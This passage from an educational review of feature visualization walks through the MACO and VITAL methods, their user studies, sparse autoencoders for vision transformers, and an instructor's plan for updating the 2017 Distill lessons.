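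The writer solved the problem by adapting a DeepDream notebook from Google. The program ran in about a minute on a laptop without a graphics processor. The writer then compared one of its pictures with the image of the same unit in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of synthetic images, and found them "not identical, but clearly the same feature".

This is a good first exercise because the student can see every step of the optimization loop and check the result against a published picture. But one match judged by eye doesn't show that such a short program works in general. The layer's name, block4_conv1, comes from the VGG family of older networks, which seem easier to visualize than newer ones. In a student-group project also titled *Feature Visualization*, Winston Zhang set out to rewrite the article's broken notebooks in PyTorch, partly to make the code easier to read.

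In both accounts, the idea attracted the learners but the software was an obstacle. An instructor can remove much of this difficulty by giving students a short program, a working set of library versions and a picture of the expected first result. The range of pixel values the network expects is worth explaining in advance, because a wrong range may spoil the picture without producing an error message.

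### How does a textbook retell the 2017 article?

Some people learn the method from a textbook or lecture and never open Distill. Koop's 2021 university slides, for example, reproduce the article's row of layers from edges to objects. *Learned Features*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, retells the article at more length and reuses many of its images.

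The chapter keeps the argument against relying on photographs, illustrated with a dog and a tennis ball. It recommends logits over probabilities without giving a reason, and it explains the connection with adversarial examples. It describes jitter, frequency penalties and learned priors, but omits the warning that a learned prior may add details of its own. It leaves out the Fourier coordinates, which the published images relied on heavily. It also leaves out the diversity term, so readers don't see how varied images can change a guess about a dog's head into a guess about fur.

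The chapter also wrongly introduces directions as different weights for the neurons within one channel, which would mean weighting positions differently. In the 2017 article, a direction combines several channels, which is why it can separate cats from cars.

The textbook improves on its source in one respect by giving the limits a separate passage, headed "Illusion of interpretability?" In it, Molnar warns against claiming to understand a network because one neuron seems to respond to daisies. Channels interact, several may detect much the same thing, and many respond to patterns people have no concept for. He also advises showing training photographs beside the synthetic images. But the chapter doesn't mention the experiments in which people predicted activations better from photographs, and it still tells readers they can conveniently run Lucid in a browser.

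### Why the recipe doesn't transfer cleanly

Working code doesn't guarantee a useful picture on a newer network, because researchers tuned the method mostly on GoogLeNet. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to the Fourier coordinates, which slow the growth of fine patterns but don't limit how strong they become. Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks these patterns eventually emerge despite this slower growth.

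To check this, Fel and colleagues used the 2017 coordinates to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer. On average, the images had much more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, which they didn't see in older networks such as VGG. The measurement confirms that the images are unnatural, but it doesn't show that depth is the cause, because a vision transformer also differs from VGG in that it cuts an image into a grid of square patches and processes each patch as a unit.

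The patch grid can also cause difficulty, because a feature may respond to a pattern only in certain positions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a feature in the first layer of a vision transformer that detects an L-shaped corner when it lines up with the grid, but not when it falls across several patches. The random shifts in the 2017 recipe may hide this dependence.

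Görgün and colleagues, who developed VITAL, report a more basic failure for 90 hidden channels of ResNet50. They compared how strongly each channel responded to synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activated it most. A randomly chosen synthetic image made with the Fourier method activated a channel more strongly than a randomly chosen one of those photographs only about 31 percent of the time. In GoogLeNet, by contrast, synthetic images had activated their channels far more strongly than photographs did.

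Part of this failure may come from the settings. Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier method with the crops, noise and learning rate recommended for MACO, and changed only how the image was set up. Their result is a good reason to be careful about using standard settings on a new network, but it doesn't show that the 2017 recipe would fail with careful tuning.

### MACO: fix the strength of each wave

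A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by two numbers. The magnitude is the wave's strength, and the phase determines where its crests fall. The 2017 method optimizes both. MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues propose, takes the magnitudes from photographs and optimizes only the phases. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

where r holds the magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels. The procedure is:

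1. Calculate the average magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This has to be done only once.
2. Start with random phases and build the image from the formula.
3. Add a little random noise, cut out a random part of the image, averaging about a quarter of it, and resize that part for the network.
4. Calculate the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the phases, and adjust the phases. The magnitudes stay fixed.
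5. Repeat from the new image. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.
6. Average the pixel gradients from all the steps, and make the parts of the image with small gradients transparent.

It may seem strange that phases alone can draw anything, but they largely determine where the edges are. Take three waves with magnitudes 1, 1/3 and 1/5:

sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x

At x = 0 each wave has a slope of 1, so the sum has a slope of 3, which makes a fairly sharp edge. Shifting the middle wave by half a cycle changes its sign, so the slope drops to 1 and the edge becomes much softer, even though the magnitudes are the same. Fel and colleagues chose the constraint partly because experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

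The fixed magnitudes keep fast waves from taking over the image. But every wave must appear at full strength, whether or not the unit needs it, so the image can't be blank. The transparency in the last step helps hide the leftover texture.

MACO's images did better than the 2017 method's on several measures. Fel and colleagues made class images with ResNetV2 and tested them on six other classifiers. DenseNet, for example, recognised 93 percent of the MACO images and 25 percent of those from the 2017 method. They also tested 174 people on the task with two covered copies of a photograph, using units from the output layers of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People did significantly better with MACO than with the 2017 method, which didn't help significantly more than having no synthetic images. The study didn't test dataset examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap with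 photographs.

MACO's advantage over the 2017 method came from combining fixed magnitudes with suitable transformations, at least as measured by FID, a score of how far images are from photographs (lower is closer). Fel and colleagues tested this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, by removing parts of MACO one after another. Full MACO scored 211 and the 2017 method 259. Without the transparency, crops and noise, MACO scored 325, slightly worse than the 2017 method without its transformations, which scored 312. A student who only fixes the magnitudes may therefore see no improvement.

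Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image may not explain a network well. A unit may respond to a pattern with an unusual mix of frequencies, which an image with average frequency magnitudes can't show faithfully.

### VITAL: match the activations of real images

MACO borrows only one average spectrum from photographs, while VITAL borrows their activations in several layers. For a hidden channel, the steps are:

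1. Cut the training photographs into patches and keep the 50 that activate the channel most, taking no more than one from each photograph.
2. Run these reference patches through the network and record the activations in four groups of layers.
3. Multiply each activation by its attribution score for the chosen channel.
4. Sort the results within each channel and average them across the patches, lowest with lowest and highest with highest.
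5. Start from a random image, and give its own sorted values the averages as targets.
6. Adjust the image to reduce the squared differences from these targets, with a small random shift at each step and light penalties on noise.

If two references have sorted values of 0, 2, 6 and 0, 4, 8, the averages in step 4 are 0, 3 and 7. For a class, Görgün and colleagues use 50 random photographs of that class and normally leave out the attribution scores. Making an image takes about 40 seconds for a class and two or three minutes for a hidden channel, so students can make several in one session.

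Görgün and colleagues first tested the images on 58 volunteers. The volunteers rated how well class images fitted a given word and how well images of hidden channels matched real patches, then described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. A language program scored how close the descriptions were to the correct class names, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that makes images only for classes. The free descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because the other tasks gave volunteers part of the answer. The comparison with real patches also favours VITAL because VITAL optimizes images to resemble such patches.

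A second study, with 42 people, followed the earlier tests in which participants predict a unit's response. It used four classes and nine hidden channels of ResNet50:

| Method | Correct for classes | Correct for hidden channels | Confidence for hidden channels (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% | 2.14 |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 87.30% | 2.05 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not available | Not available |

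The decimal places make the differences between the methods look larger than they are. If the nine questions about hidden channels were divided equally among three methods, each method received 126 answers, which fits the percentages exactly. VITAL then had 120 correct answers and MACO 112. Even if every answer were independent, a difference of eight would not quite be statistically significant by the usual standard. The scores are also much higher than the 67 percent that people reached with synthetic images in 2021, so the questions were probably easier. There was no comparison group that saw no synthetic images, so it is impossible to tell how much any of the methods helped.

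### The return of the reference photographs

VITAL brings back the dependence on photographs that the 2017 article tried to avoid. The attribution scores are meant to reduce the problems this causes, so the picture of a hidden channel also depends on how good those scores are.

Görgün and colleagues measured part of this dependence by adding photographs of other classes to the references. Adding 20 of them reduced the share of class images that CLIP recognised from 66.6 to 47.3 percent. ResNet50, the network under study, still assigned 99.9 percent of the images to the intended class, so a student who checks only that score would not notice the faulty references.

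The attribution scores also make images more faithful to the network but harder to read. When Görgün and colleagues applied them to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, most of the mushroom disappeared and the cap remained. They take this as a sign that the network relies on the cap, but they usually leave the scores out for classes because people understand a whole object more easily. A complete mushroom in a VITAL image therefore doesn't show that the network uses the stem. Some images fail outright, such as those for "scorpion" and "water snake" on one vision transformer.

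### Sparse autoencoders as an answer to the doubt about neurons

Better pictures don't help much if the unit itself has several meanings. Sparse autoencoders answer the 2017 article's doubt about neurons by learning better directions from data. One common type computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is an activation vector and b is an offset. The matrix W_enc turns x into a long list of feature strengths, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and W_dec uses the remaining features z to rebuild the vector as x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and because only a few may be active at once, each tends to take on a single meaning.

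In the earlier example with neurons A and B, a cat gives the activations (1, 0) and a car gives (1, 1). An autoencoder could learn these two vectors as its directions, with A − B as the strength of the cat feature and B as the strength of the car feature. Each feature then responds to only one of the two, although neuron A responds to both.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested whether features found by autoencoders are easier to understand than ordinary neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, then rated pictures of features and neurons, mixed together, without knowing which was which. They rated features higher in every layer, and 16 people from outside the field agreed. The ratings measure whether a unit seemed to have a clear meaning, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new photograph.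 Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those near the beginning or end, and some represented abstract things such as the narrow space between two objects.

The researchers pictured each feature without optimization, by showing the photographs and small patches that activated it most, together with the class that activated it most. They found that the patches and the class made features much easier to interpret than whole photographs alone. Other recent work uses optimization. Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted the 2017 remedies to autoencoder features in 2026, and Colin and colleagues gave participants MACO images along with photographs and heat maps. Zhou and colleagues object that choosing photographs above a cutoff tends to return examples that barely pass it, so a slightly different cutoff can change what the feature seems to mean. Their diffusion-based method avoids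 the cutoff.

### What can an instructor keep?

The articles' explanations and interactive figures don't depend on Lucid, so the broken notebooks don't affect them. The rest of the material needs different amounts of work:

| Part of the lesson | What to do today |
|---|---|
| Explanations, figures and the appendix of channels | Use unchanged |
| The optimization loop | Use unchanged, in a short program that students can read |
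| Notebooks for GoogLeNet | Substitute the TensorFlow 2 copy of Lucid, or Lucent with tested library versions |
| Synthetic images for newer networks | Substitute MACO, or VITAL if students can inspect the references |
| Channels as the units of study | Supplement with sparse autoencoder features |
| Synthetic images as evidence | Supplement with photographs and measured activations |

GoogLeNet is still the best network for a first class, because students can compare their results with the published pictures. A second session could use ResNet50, where the original method will probably need changes to work well. Students could visualize one hidden channel with each of the Fourier method, MACO and VITAL, and list the details that appear in only one picture. They could then remove each detail from a photograph and check whether the channel's activation falls.
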